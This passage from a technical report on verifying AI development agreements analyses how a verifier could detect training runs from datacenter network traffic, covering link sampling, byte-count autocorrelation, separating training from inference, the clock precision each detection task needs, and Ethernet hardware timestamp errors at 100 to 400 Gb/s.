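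Commenters on LessWrong also questioned whether one hit is enough, since frequent false alarms would help a cheater hide, just as frequent hash mismatches would. They worried mainly about false alarms from AI systems that would judge whether the prover's outputs broke the rules, but a rounding difference or a frame lost by the capture device could also cause one. Cankaya's overview calls for testing to find the typical false alarms. It also calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, to establish whether the cause was an error or cheating, but doesn't specify what that procedure would be.

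### What a single link cannot show

Recording one link at a time also hides how the links work together. When an all-reduce spreads over 256 links, the verifier records one link's share and misses what the other 255 carry at the same time. The selector can't follow the operation from link to link unless both the switch and the receiver are much faster than current commercial equipment.

This matters less for checking declared work, because a chunk captured late in a ring all-reduce already contains contributions from most of the accelerators in the group. If the chunk matches the rerun, it supports the prover's account of all those accelerators.

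The scale of undeclared work is harder to estimate. An unexplained tensor shows that a hidden job exists, but not whether it runs on 16 accelerators or 16,000. The verifier could estimate the job's share of the traffic from the share of samples that nobody can explain, with some statistical error, but would need many samples. Extra selectors would help only a little. Eight complete sets at $25,000 each would together cost about 1.7% of the unit's price and still cover only eight links at a time. To watch a whole collective as it happens, the verifier would have to monitor all the links at once and record much less about each one.

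## The case for measuring only traffic volume and timing

At a minimum, a verifier could record how much data crosses each link and when. A device could count the bytes sent in each direction on each of the 256 links in the unit described earlier, and store every count each tenth of a second. At eight bytes per count, these records would take up about 3.5 gigabytes a day, while the frames themselves could take up 2,200 petabytes. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so they expect taps to need heavy sampling, processing on the spot, or both.

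The case for byte counts depends on the claim that they reveal what the accelerators are doing, because training produces regular bursts between fixed partners, with repeating message sizes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses workload classification, which means sorting jobs into types by outside signs like these, using measurements from AI chips or from other devices such as network switches. Baker and colleagues also include workload classification, but only among the less robust supplements to their six main sets of tools.

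### Why training traffic is so regular

Large training jobs usually divide the work in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators its own copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism divides the layers of each copy into stages, which pass activations forward and gradients back. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within a layer, which takes so much communication that operators usually keep it inside one server. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job on 512 GPUs, with eight copies of the model, eight pipeline stages per copy and eight GPUs sharing each stage.

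This layout normally stays fixed for the whole run, so each GPU keeps the same partners. In the 512-GPU job, each GPU communicates over the network with only nine others, which matches its seven counterparts in the other copies plus one neighbor on either side in the pipeline.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains how message sizes follow from the model's dimensions. A gradient's size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bytes per number. The activations take up *B* × *T* × *d* × *s* bytes, where *B* is the number of text sequences in the batch, *T* the tokens per sequence, *d* the numbers per token and *s* the bytes per number. With one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 16,384 numbers per token and two bytes per number, each transfer of activations between pipeline stages is 268 megabytes.

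The pattern repeats at each training step, with a large burst when the copies combine their gradients. It doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so encrypting the payloads doesn't hide it. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and exchange updates over a network. An attacker who listens to the encrypted wireless traffic can infer which type of neural network the devices are training. The same principle applies to AI clusters, though they are much larger. But if the prover also encrypts the network addresses in the headers, the verifier has only byte counts to work with.

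### Finding a training job in byte counts

A simple detector first divides time into bins and adds up each link's bytes in every bin. Suppose a job repeats the all-reduce from the first section, in which each accelerator sends 19.7 gigabytes, every ten seconds. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 5 gigabytes in a 100-millisecond bin, so each burst fills almost four bins and the next 96 are nearly empty. Ten minutes of traffic gives 6,000 bins.

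The next step is to find the period. The detector compares the record with a copy of itself shifted by *h* bins, using a measure called autocorrelation:

*r*(*h*) = Σ (*x*(*t*) − *m*)(*x*(*t* + *h*) − *m*) / Σ (*x*(*t*) − *m*)²

Here *x*(*t*) is the number of bytes in bin *t* and *m* is the average over all bins. The upper sum covers every bin that has another bin *h* bins later, and the lower sum covers all bins. The value of *r*(*h*) is close to 1 when busy bins are followed *h* bins later by other busy bins, and around zero or slightly negative when they are followed by idle ones.

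In the example, *r* is −0.04 for a shift of five seconds and 0.98 for a shift of ten. It is also about 0.75 for a shift of a single bin, because a burst four bins long overlaps itself. The detector therefore looks for a peak only after *r* has fallen. It takes the first high peak, because shifts of 20 and 30 seconds also produce peaks. Pipeline traffic repeats within each step, which can add smaller peaks at shorter shifts. If the bins varied independently, *r* would typically differ from zero by only about 0.013, so even a weak rhythm could stand out. Real traffic is rarely that random, so the verifier would have to set the threshold using traffic known to be harmless.

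Real training steps also vary in length. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites evidence that overheating GPUs, busy processors and congested links can slow a job by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Averaging over a day would blur the peak, so the detector has to analyze short stretches of data and track the period as it changes.

The detector then groups the links by applying the same formula to each pair, which means 32,640 pairs for 256 links. It uses one link's counts as *x*(*t*) and the other's as *x*(*t* + *h*), subtracts each link's average, and rescales the result so that a perfect match is 1. The accelerators in a job wait for one another, so the delay between their bursts stays nearly constant. The delay between two unrelated jobs with steps of 10 and 10.3 seconds shifts by 0.3 seconds per step and takes every possible value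 in under six minutes. The detector joins any two links that match well, and each connected set of links should belong to one job.

Finally, the detector looks for the communication groups within each set. Links whose bursts coincide and carry the same number of bytes are probably taking part in the same kind of collective. A burst of 19.7 gigabytes in a ring of 64 implies a gradient of 10 gigabytes, or 5 billion parameters per accelerator at two bytes each. *Opus* (2026) explains that a GPU doesn't use all its communication groups at once, and that short idle periods separate the phases. These gaps help the detector assign successive bursts on one link to different groups.

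Byte counts alone often can't finish this last step. The 512-GPU job has 64 data-parallel groups of eight. If they all combine their gradients at the end of the training step, the counts show one burst on 512 links but not which eight links belong to the same group. The counts also can't distinguish a ring all-reduce from a reduce-scatter followed immediately by an all-gather, because the traffic is the same.

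What the verifier can learn also depends on where it measures. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes switches that spread traffic evenly over all their uplinks, the links to the next layer of switches. The counts are then nearly the same on every uplink, so the verifier might still find the rhythm but could not identify the groups. Placing taps between the servers and the first switches would avoid this problem, as would reading the addresses in the headers.

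### What cloud operators have inferred from their own networks

Two cloud operators have recovered the groups by adding other information to the timing. Customers keep the details of their training jobs private, so the operators worked them out from network traffic to find faults.

The system that Liu and colleagues built at Alibaba Cloud uses the physical layout. It monitors more than 40,000 network cards and records each card's throughput as an average over one second. The highest averages in a typical job were about 15 Gb/s, although the real peaks came close to the full speed of the link. The system works as follows:

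1. It breaks each card's record into short overlapping windows and measures how strongly each frequency appears in each window, a method called the short-time Fourier transform.
2. It clusters cards with similar frequency patterns, since cards at the same position in different copies of the model should behave alike. The groups must be close to equal in size, their average size (rounded) must divide the total number of cards, and no group may contain two cards from the same server.
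3. It reads off the number of copies from the size of the groups. If 512 cards fall into groups of eight, the job has eight copies, with 64 GPUs each.
4. It orders the pipeline stages by time, because the same burst appears earlier in one stage than in the next.

Liu and colleagues report 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall for detecting network failures. These figures don't measure the share of groups that the system inferred correctly, though the recall is some indirect evidence. The system tests only the paths it infers a job is using, so a badly wrong inference would probably have left more failures undetected. However, the researchers counted missed failures from user complaints, which may be incomplete. The system also starts with information that a verifier would have to get from the prover, such as which cards belong to each job. It can fail on debugging jobs or on new ways of dividing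 up a model.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) offers much better evidence of accuracy. Huawei Cloud researchers deployed the system on a training platform, where it uses flow records from the switches. A flow is a series of frames between the same two endpoints, and each record gives its start time, duration, size, source, destination and the switches it passed through. The researchers don't report the resolution of the times.

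The system first puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same set. This can produce several sets for one job, because the switches can't see traffic inside a server. The system therefore merges sets that occupy exactly the same servers. (Two separate jobs spread over exactly the same servers would merge as well.)

Next, it examines each communicating pair of GPUs. Gaps between flows are longer between training steps than within them, so a statistical test for sudden changes can locate the step boundaries. The system then counts the different flow sizes in each step. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs all have the same size, while a data-parallel exchange usually splits into flows of several sizes. The system uses the most common count across steps, so a few lost or repeated records don't change the result. It also corrects some mistakes using the fact that if GPU A shares a data-parallel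 group with B, and B with C, then A and C must share one too.

From one minute of records, the system found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers checked this result with the people running the jobs. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the system classified every pair correctly. Without the logical correction, its accuracy was 96% with one minute of records and 99.6% with ten. For another 1,024-GPU job, the researchers reconstructed the timeline of training steps, which matched the job's own logs to within 0.3%. If that error refers to step length, it would be 30 milliseconds for a ten-second step.

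These results show that flow records can reveal how a training job is organized. But Jiang and colleagues evaluated the system on training jobs, so they didn't measure how often it would mistake other workloads for training. Its first stage would group the GPUs of an inference service in the same way. The operator also supplied the map of which GPUs are in which servers, and a verifier would have to check such a map before relying on it.

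### Telling training from inference

Inference on large models also produces collectives, because the models don't fit on one accelerator, so detecting a collective is not enough to identify training. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists all-reduce, reduce-scatter, all-gather and all-to-all among the operations that inference uses. Inference services may also move KV caches, the stored intermediate results for a user's text, from one group of accelerators to another.

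The timing and size of the messages should be more informative. *NetKV* (2026) explains that training repeats an all-reduce of fixed size at every step, whereas a KV cache moves when a request comes in and varies in size with the length of the input. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a typical all-to-all during inference transfers a few megabytes, thousands of times less than the 10-gigabyte gradient in the example.

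The volume of traffic between pods may also help distinguish training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting the connections between pods so that inference can still pass its input and output tokens but a large training run might take 100 times longer. By the same reasoning, heavy traffic between pods would suggest training, unless an inference service was moving KV caches between them.

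This argument is based on how the software works. The closest experiments on telling training from inference measured other things, either instead of network traffic or alongside it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters on NVIDIA GPUs once a second. Two gave the data rates into and out of the GPU over PCIe, and the rest covered measures such as power, temperature and memory use. When nobody tried to disguise the work, their classifier was 98.2% accurate and mistook about 3% of other work for training, which would mean about 30 false alarms per 1,000 inference jobs. It would probably do worse with only the two data rates.

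Kimpson and colleagues tested whether rhythm alone could reveal training, using the simulated power draw of a data center. Training alternates between computing at high power and communicating at low power, about once a second in their model. Inference has no steady rhythm because the software adds and removes requests at every step. Their detector estimates how the rhythm most likely speeds up and slows down over time. Tests for a single fixed frequency failed once the time per training step drifted. With at least two readings a second, the detector detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each observation lasted five minutes, so continuous monitoring would produce about three false alarms a day unless the verifier combined several observations.

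The same cycle should appear on the network links, perhaps more clearly, since the accelerators exchange gradients during the low-power phase. But Kimpson and colleagues had to choose many of the settings for simulated inference, and a real service may behave differently. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses real measurements and reports 97% accuracy in separating training from inference and non-AI work. These were power readings from a single GPU, taken ten million times a second, so they are weak evidence about traffic between thousands of GPUs.

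A regular rhythm doesn't prove that a cluster is training a model either. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector finds any periodic schedule, whatever the workload. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a neuroscience job whose GPUs communicated in a cycle of about 17 minutes, with extra bursts roughly once a minute. Many scientific simulations also exchange data at every time step. Conversely, reinforcement learning can be mistaken for inference, because the model spends much of its training time generating text.

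The cloud operators also studied customers who had no reason to mislead them, whereas a prover could reshape its traffic to hide a training run.

Even with a perfect classifier, the verifier couldn't confirm which data went into a declared run or what the resulting model can do, because two runs with the same model design and different training data can produce identical counts. It could still compare the declared model size, step time and number of accelerators with the traffic, and notice training in a data center that had declared only inference.

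### Coarse clocks, but a receiver on every link

This approach can use much coarser timestamps than the other two. On a full 400 Gb/s link, a 100-millisecond bin holds about 1.2 million RoCE frames with 4,096 bytes of data each. If the clock is off by one millisecond, only about 1% of them end up in the wrong bin, so the clocks at different capture points need to agree only to within a few milliseconds.

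The record can be too coarse. One-second averages worked for Liu and colleagues, whose customers' training steps typically took about 30 seconds, but a job with one-second steps would need shorter bins. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that counters read every 60 seconds averaged out bursts shorter than a second, and that totals for a whole pod couldn't be divided among the jobs running there.

Some frame loss is also tolerable, since a burst with 1% of its frames missing still has the same timing and almost the same size. The device also doesn't need to write frames to disk. It can update its totals and discard each frame, or keep a table of flows if the verifier wants the addresses.

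Measuring only volume and timing requires the verifier to watch all the links at once. With random sampling, 256 links can share one receiver through an optical selector, but with this approach each link needs its own. If every receiver needed a $5,000 FPGA, covering both directions would cost $2.6 million per unit, the same as the hashing hardware for full capture, so this approach would save money only with much cheaper counting devices. The prover's switches already count the bytes on every port, but the verifier would have to trust the prover's equipment to report them correctly.

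## How much timing precision the detection of collectives needs

Counting bytes in 100-millisecond bins works even if the clocks at different capture points disagree by a few milliseconds. A verifier who timestamps individual frames could also try to find which links carry the same collective, or follow a chunk of gradient around a ring. The clock offset then has to be smaller than the time between the events the verifier wants to tell apart. The estimates below are original calculations from message sizes, link speeds and network delays, not published requirements. Measurements from real clusters provide a check on them.

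### A large all-reduce and a small one

Suppose 64 accelerators, each with one 400 Gb/s link, combine 1 GiB of gradient in a ring. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) describes data-parallel flows that reach gigabytes, so this size is realistic. Each accelerator divides its gradient into 64 chunks of 16 MiB, and sending one chunk takes 0.34 milliseconds. The reduce-scatter and all-gather take 63 steps each, so the whole operation takes 42 milliseconds.

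This leaves out headers and network delay. With 4,096 bytes of data per frame, headers and the gaps between frames add about 2%. Avesani and colleagues also put the overhead for large messages at a few percent under favorable conditions, but warn that retransmissions and congestion control can add more.

For the delay, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, use a standard model in which delivering a message of *m* bytes takes

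*T* = *L* + (*m* − 1) × *G* + 2*o*

Here *L* is the latency, or the time the first byte takes to cross the network, *G* is the time to send one byte, and *o* is the fixed processing time at each end. On Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, the latency between servers is about 4 microseconds, which adds only about 1% to a step of 0.34 milliseconds.

The same delay dominates when many accelerators combine a small amount of data. If 1,024 accelerators combine 25 megabytes, each chunk is about 24 kilobytes, or six RoCE frames. The link sends each chunk in half a microsecond, and the chunk then takes another 4 microseconds to arrive. The 2,046 steps take about 9 milliseconds, but each link is sending data for only 1 millisecond of that time.

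The table includes 4 microseconds of latency per step but leaves out headers and processing costs:

| | 1 GiB, 64 accelerators | 25 MB, 1,024 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 16 MiB | 24.4 KB |
| Number of steps | 126 | 2,046 |
| Sending one chunk at 400 Gb/s | 336 µs | 0.49 µs |
| Sending one chunk at 800 Gb/s | 168 µs | 0.24 µs |
| One step with latency, 400 Gb/s | 340 µs | 4.5 µs |
| One step with latency, 800 Gb/s | 172 µs | 4.2 µs |
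| Whole operation, 400 Gb/s | 42.8 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Whole operation, 800 Gb/s | 21.6 ms | 8.7 ms |

Doubling the link speed nearly halves the large operation but shortens the small one by only about 5%.

A ring of 1,024 accelerators is an extreme case. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) reports that the largest collective in a job typically involves hundreds of GPUs, even when the job uses tens of thousands. NVIDIA's library also chooses between rings and trees based on the message size and the number of GPUs, and a tree needs far fewer sequential steps.

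Long chains of small delays do occur, though. Bonato and colleagues recorded a training run of xAI's Grok on 4,096 GPUs. In their model of that run, the chain of operations that set the total runtime included about 22,500 messages between servers once latency exceeded 50 microseconds.

### How the steps look on a tapped link

Real servers usually hold several accelerators, which changes the first example. Suppose each server has eight, each with its own network card, and the library splits the all-reduce into eight channels, one per card. Each link then carries an eighth of the data in 2 MiB chunks. A step takes 42 microseconds, and the whole operation takes about 5 milliseconds.

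But seven of every eight hops now take place inside a server, where the taps don't capture them. A chunk that crosses one tapped link crosses the next one eight steps later. The burst is shorter, but the interval between these two crossings is still about 336 microseconds.

The library also makes the steps harder to see. Bonato and colleagues explain that the library divides the data into slices and can receive one slice while it adds up or sends another. The link therefore doesn't go idle between steps, and the 126 steps merge into one nearly continuous burst.

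Gangidi and colleagues list 512 kilobytes as the typical message size that a network card handles in a ring collective, and 128 kilobytes in an all-to-all. Sending these messages at 400 Gb/s takes about 10 and 2.6 microseconds. An accelerator in a ring could receive one message and start passing on the result after about 15 microseconds, including latency, or about 9 microseconds at 800 Gb/s. This is long before the rest of a 16 MiB chunk has arrived.

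### Four tasks and the offset each can tolerate

Only one of the four tasks below becomes noticeably harder at 800 Gb/s, because faster links don't shorten computation pauses or propagation delays in fiber.

| Task | What sets the limit | Tolerated offset, 400 Gb/s | Tolerated offset, 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that training steps repeat | Training step of about 1 to 30 s | A few milliseconds | About the same |
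| Finding which links burst together | Idle gaps, mostly over 1 ms | Tens to hundreds of microseconds | About the same |
| Ordering the steps of a collective | Ring step of 340 µs (large example) or 4.5 µs (small) | Under 170 µs or 2.2 µs | Under 86 µs or 2.1 µs |
| Following one frame between two capture points | One-way delay, from 150 ns over 30 m of fiber to about 4 µs between servers | Less than the delay | About the same |

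To detect a rhythm in the traffic on a single link, the device only needs a clock that runs steadily from one training step to the next. Clocks need to agree with each other only when the verifier adds up or compares traffic from several links.

The verifier can also find which links burst together when their clocks disagree by milliseconds, if it watches for long enough. The method in the previous section compares two links over many training steps and looks for a nearly constant delay between their bursts. A constant clock offset becomes part of that delay. Drift is worse because it changes the measured delay over time. If one clock gains ten microseconds on another every second, the offset grows by a millisecond in 100 seconds.

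The finer figure in the table is for matching individual bursts or telling successive phases of one job apart. If the offset is longer than the idle gap between two phases, the end of one phase on link A can appear to coincide with the start of the next on link B. With a gap of one millisecond, an offset of 100 microseconds leaves a comfortable margin. For shorter gaps, the offset needs to be in the tens of microseconds.

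Ordering the steps of a collective requires tighter timing. Suppose links A and B carry the steps of the large all-reduce at the same times, but B's clock is 200 microseconds ahead. The middle of step 10 on link B then gets a timestamp within step 11 on link A. The verifier can match steps correctly across the two links only if the offset is less than half a step, which gives the 170 microseconds in the table. When slices are forwarded after about 15 microseconds, an offset below 7 microseconds would be safer, even for the large all-reduce.

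This applies only across links, because a device can keep the frames from its own link in the order they arrived. Pipeline stages are also easier to order. The 268-megabyte activation transfer described earlier takes 5.4 milliseconds at 400 Gb/s, and a stage that has to wait for all of it starts at least that much later than the stage before it. A verifier could order those stages even with an offset of a few milliseconds.

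The last task is to follow one frame through the switches between two accelerators. The frame cannot be followed around the whole ring because, during a reduce-scatter, each accelerator changes a chunk's contents by adding its own numbers before passing it on. If the first capture point's clock is ahead of the second's by more than the travel time between them, the frame appears to arrive before it left, as in the earlier example with 30 meters of fiber.

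The tolerable offset therefore depends on where the capture points are. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* reports that in a cluster spread over several buildings, latency is 7 times as high between racks as within a rack, 15 times as high between larger zones of the network, and 30 times as high between buildings. A pair of capture points in separate buildings could thus tolerate about four times the offset of a pair in neighboring racks. Congestion delays some frames, but others pass through empty queues, so the offset has to be smaller than the shortest delay.

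### How long real training steps, bursts and gaps last

Measured training steps fit the first row of the table. From a recorded trace, Bonato and colleagues calculated that one training step of Meta's language model Llama 8B on 16 GPUs would take at least 0.84 seconds. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* describes a 16-GPU job at Princeton University, probably model training, that repeated the same pattern every 7 seconds for 12 hours with almost no noise. Its network cards ran at their full 100 Gb/s for two seconds at a time, and the GPUs were idle for one second in each cycle. At Alibaba Cloud, customers' steps typically took about 30 seconds. An offset of a few milliseconds is under 1% of the shortest of these times.

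The Llama trace also shows why matching individual bursts requires better clocks. Each GPU takes part in 202 collectives per training step, or one every 4 milliseconds on average. If the clocks on two links differed by that much, a verifier could easily match a burst on one link to the wrong burst on the other. Comparing burst sizes would only partly help, because the 202 collectives belong to just 15 types, and every collective of a given type moves the same amount of data.

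Bursts in production clusters also last milliseconds. Gangidi and colleagues report that Meta's flows switched on and off on that timescale and could reach the full speed of the network card. *Alibaba HPN*, which covers the network Alibaba designed for training language models, describes a few periodic bursts of around 400 Gb/s on each server. General cloud computing, by contrast, produces millions of flows, often below 10 Gb/s.

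Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024) measured the traffic from training an image classifier with 25 million parameters on a smaller testbed with 100 Gb/s links (*On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*). Long quiet periods alternated with series of bursts, and the number of bursts in a series was related to the number of layers in the model. The traffic rate in the busiest 5 milliseconds was more than 60 times the average. Since no link could exceed 100 Gb/s, the average must have been below 1.7 Gb/s, and a device that reported only averages would have shown a nearly idle link.

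Bursts in general data center traffic can be much shorter. *High-Resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts* studied racks in a large production data center and found that more than 70% of bursts lasted at most tens of microseconds. It concluded that observing synchronized behavior requires measurements every few tens to hundreds of microseconds, which matches the second row of the table. Bursts from a large training job usually last far longer, so the lower end of that range is probably finer than necessary.

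The best evidence on idle gaps comes from Ding and colleagues, who studied whether an optical switch could rearrange a network between phases of a training job. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Perlmutter supercomputer and measured the pauses between phases that used different communication groups. More than 75% of the pauses lasted longer than a millisecond, and those before a reduce-scatter, the operation that moved the most data, averaged about a second. The median pause was also longer than a millisecond in three other experiments with different models and layouts.

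Gaps shrink when more GPUs share a fixed amount of work. When Ding and colleagues simulated a much larger job, the median gap fell from 187 milliseconds with 2,048 GPUs to 23.9 milliseconds with 16,384. Even 23.9 milliseconds is more than 200 times an offset of 100 microseconds. The difficult cases are gaps below a millisecond, which made up as much as a quarter of those measured on Perlmutter. A verifier with an offset of hundreds of microseconds would confuse some of the phases they separate, but could use thousands of repetitions to correct the mistakes.

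Real bursts don't end at the same moment on every link, which limits the benefit of better clocks. Bortok and Sheth present all-to-all tests by Keysight, a maker of network test equipment, in *Validating and Tuning High-Throughput Ethernet Fabrics for AI and HPC*. The slowest 5% of data transfers took at least 0.7% to 3.9% longer than the median, depending on the test. At the speeds they report, exchanging one gigabyte among 32 endpoints takes a little over 20 milliseconds, so this gap is roughly 0.1 to 0.9 milliseconds. Two links in the same collective can therefore finish hundreds of microseconds apart even if their clocks agree perfectly. These were test runs, and congestion in a shared cluster could widen the gap.

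Bursts may also build up gradually. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) models one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model on an ideal 400 Gb/s network. Pipeline traffic forms rectangular bursts, but other traffic peaks only while several flows overlap. The verifier would do better to compare the whole shape of two bursts than to rely on their exact start times.

Very short measurements have a similar drawback. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes software that tracks each network card's bandwidth at microsecond scale to find failing links. Estimates based on single messages were unstable whenever other traffic was present, so the software averages over a sliding window whose length operators choose. A verifier looking for collectives might likewise have to average over many frames, even with precise timestamps.

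### Tasks that need nanoseconds

Measuring how long a single frame waits in a switch does require nanosecond precision. If one RoCE frame with 4,096 bytes of data waits for another to leave, the delay is only 84 nanoseconds at 400 Gb/s. To detect this delay by comparing timestamps from both sides of the switch, the verifier needs a clock offset well below 84 nanoseconds, perhaps 10 nanoseconds at 400 Gb/s and less on faster links.

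Serious congestion is much easier to measure. Gangidi and colleagues set switches in Meta's 200 Gb/s network to start marking frames once a queue reached 5 megabytes. A queue that long takes 200 microseconds to empty at 200 Gb/s, so the delay would be clearly visible with clocks that agree to within ten microseconds.

A single clock is enough to detect some slowdowns. In Meta's clusters, a sender transmits a message only after the receiver has sent it a small clear-to-send frame. A device that records both directions of the receiver's link can measure the time between that frame leaving and the data arriving. If the interval suddenly grows, either the network or the sender has slowed down, but this measurement can't show which.

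Reading signals hidden in frame spacing also requires fine timestamps. A sender could delay some frames by 20 nanoseconds and not others, using each delay to encode one bit. The verifier needs fine timestamp resolution and a clock that stays steady from one frame to the next. It doesn't need a small offset between capture points, because all the frames are on the same link.

Such a channel would be of little use for hidden training. A full 400 Gb/s link carries about 12 million of these frames a second in each direction, so one bit per frame gives 12 megabits per second. At that rate, sending a 10-gigabyte gradient would take almost two hours, compared with a fifth of a second at the link's full speed. More elaborate encodings could carry several bits per frame but would still be thousands of times slower than the link's full speed.

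Leaking secrets out of the data center is a more realistic use, since even a slow channel can carry valuable data over weeks. But the gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues removes the original spacing, so the verifier doesn't need to measure it.

None of the three views of what to record requires clocks to agree to within nanoseconds. With full capture, the verifier checks a frame's contents against the prover's data or a rerun. The timestamp only has to show which part of the prover's log to consult, and the log's labels can help with that. The same is true of random samples, which come from one link at a time and so need no comparison between links. Recording only volume and timing relies most on precise timestamps. Its most demanding practical task is matching bursts across links, for which a precision of tens of microseconds should be enough.

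Capture hardware much more precise than this could still help find faults and check the clocks, but it would not necessarily reveal more about a prover who wants to hide. In Bonato and colleagues' model, varying latency from 1 to 50 microseconds, the range typical of current fabrics, had almost no effect on the runtime of two large training jobs. A prover could therefore add random delays of tens of microseconds with little slowdown and scramble any finer pattern, and nanosecond clocks would only let a verifier measure those delays more precisely.

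Hiding patterns at the scale of milliseconds would slow a job more. When Bonato and colleagues raised the latency of every message between servers from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond, the predicted runtime of the Grok job on 4,096 GPUs rose from about 11 seconds to 31. On 16 GPUs, it rose by less than 0.3%, so a prover could disguise a small job with far less slowdown. A prover could also delay only the start of each collective. In the Llama example, adding a millisecond to each of the 202 collectives would lengthen a training step by up to 24%, or by less if the GPUs could keep computing during the delays.

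## How accurately hardware can timestamp frames at 400 Gb/s and above

At 400 Gb/s, the known errors in hardware timestamps are mostly a few nanoseconds each, thousands of times smaller than the tens of microseconds of accuracy a verifier needs to match bursts across links. They arise because frames don't all take the same time to get from the fiber to the point where the device reads its clock. Network engineers have studied these errors closely because 5G mobile networks need radios whose clocks agree to within tens or hundreds of nanoseconds.

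### Where the device reads its clock

A timestamp should give the moment when a frame crossed from the fiber into the device. But the device can't recognize the start of a frame until it has merged the lanes and corrected errors, so it reads its clock at the boundary between the physical layer, which does this work, and the MAC. It then subtracts the time the frame took to get that far:

timestamp = clock reading − delay

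*Time Synchronization Clarifications for 802.3dj* (de Koos, 2024) divides the delay into two parts. One part depends on the buffers and wiring inside the chip. It stays constant while the link is up but can change each time the link restarts. The Ethernet standard caps the total delay but otherwise leaves this part to the chip maker, who must either design the chip so that the delay is known or build in circuits to measure it. A verifier who samples links at random would restart the receiver whenever the optical selector moved, so the timestamp error could change with each move. This would do little harm, because random sampling doesn't compare times across links.

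The other part of the delay can vary from frame to frame. According to Ofelt's *Background for ER1 PTP Accuracy Issue* (2024), if the device subtracts a constant anyway, the effect is the same as if the fiber kept changing length at random.

The fiber between the splitter and the capture device's receiver also adds a delay of about 5 ns per meter. The verifier can measure the fiber and subtract this delay, but a one-meter mistake would cause an error about as large as all the frame-to-frame variation at 400 Gb/s.

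### What makes the delay vary

The smallest error arises when two devices timestamp different points in the frame. The Ethernet standard originally put the timestamp point at the beginning of the last byte of the preamble, which marks the start of the frame. PTP, the protocol that aligns clocks by exchanging timestamped messages, puts it at the beginning of the next byte. If two devices use different points, their timestamps differ by the duration of one byte, which is 8 ns at 1 Gb/s but only 0.02 ns at 400 Gb/s.

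Idles, the filler characters a link transmits when it has nothing to send, cause a somewhat larger error. The physical layer adds or removes some of them to compensate for small differences in clock speed, and each extra idle delays everything behind it. The sender and receiver make these adjustments independently, so they don't cancel out.

The alignment markers that the receiver uses to line up the lanes interrupt the data in a similar way. In Ofelt's example, two frames leave the sender's MAC 50 ns apart, but a 25 ns marker inserted between them makes them reach the receiver 75 ns apart. (Real markers at 400 Gb/s are much shorter.) The receiver removes the marker, which restores the original gap. But the transmitter also has to delete idles to make room for markers, and the receiver adds idles back in different places, so some of the error remains.

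Dividing data among lanes creates a delay that depends on the lane. The transmitter assigns blocks of data to the lanes in turn, then sends one block on every lane at once, so the first lane's block waits for all the others and the last lane's block hardly waits. At the receiver, the last lane's block waits longest because the first lane's block moves on first. The two waits always add up to the same total, but the old rules didn't specify how to divide that total between the two devices. Some manufacturers could therefore correct for each lane separately while others used a constant.

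The lanes can also arrive at different times if their fibers differ in length. The receiver holds the early lanes until the latest one arrives, and the standard specifies that the delay is measured on that lane. On a DR4 link, the slowest of the four tapped fibers therefore determines the timestamp.

Error correction adds a delay in each device that varies in a repeating pattern. At 100 Gb/s, the 30 check symbols in each block take 2.8 ns to send. Data at the start of a block has the longest delay in the transmitter and the shortest in the receiver, so the total delay is constant. The standard addressed this in 2018 by recommending that both devices calculate their delays as if every frame began at the start of a block.

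### Why 100 Gb/s links had larger errors than 400 Gb/s links

In July 2019, two engineers at the chipmaker Microchip proposed that the IEEE's Ethernet working group, known as 802.3, tighten its timing rules. In their presentation, Gorshe and Tse (2019), in *Improving PTP Timestamping Accuracy on Ethernet Interfaces*, calculated how far each cause could change the delay, in nanoseconds, at one end of a link:

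| Link speed | Reference point | One idle | Alignment markers | Lanes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 8 | 16 | none | none | 24 |
| 10 Gb/s | 0.8 | 3.2 | none | none | 4 |
| 25 Gb/s | 0.32 | 1.28 | 2.56 | none | 4.16 |
| 40 Gb/s | 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 13 |
| 100 Gb/s | 0.08 | 0.64 | 12.8 | 12.16 | 25.68 |
| 200 Gb/s | 0.04 | 0.32 | 2.56 | 2.24 | 5.16 |
| 400 Gb/s | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 2.4 | 5.14 |

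The 100 Gb/s standard had the largest total because it divides the data into 20 logical lanes that share a fairly slow link. Sending 20 markers of 64 bits each takes 12.8 ns at 100 Gb/s. The 400 Gb/s standard has 16 logical lanes, and 16 markers of the same size would take only 2.56 ns. Lane delays also shrink, because the first block waits for 15 others instead of 19, and each takes a quarter of the time.

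Gorshe and Tse were mainly concerned about 100 Gb/s. A clock that passes time along a network receives on one port and transmits on another, so the errors of the two interfaces add up. At 100 Gb/s these errors total 51 ns, while Class C, the strictest class of telecom clock with a defined limit, allowed 30 ns from all causes. At 400 Gb/s they total about 10 ns.

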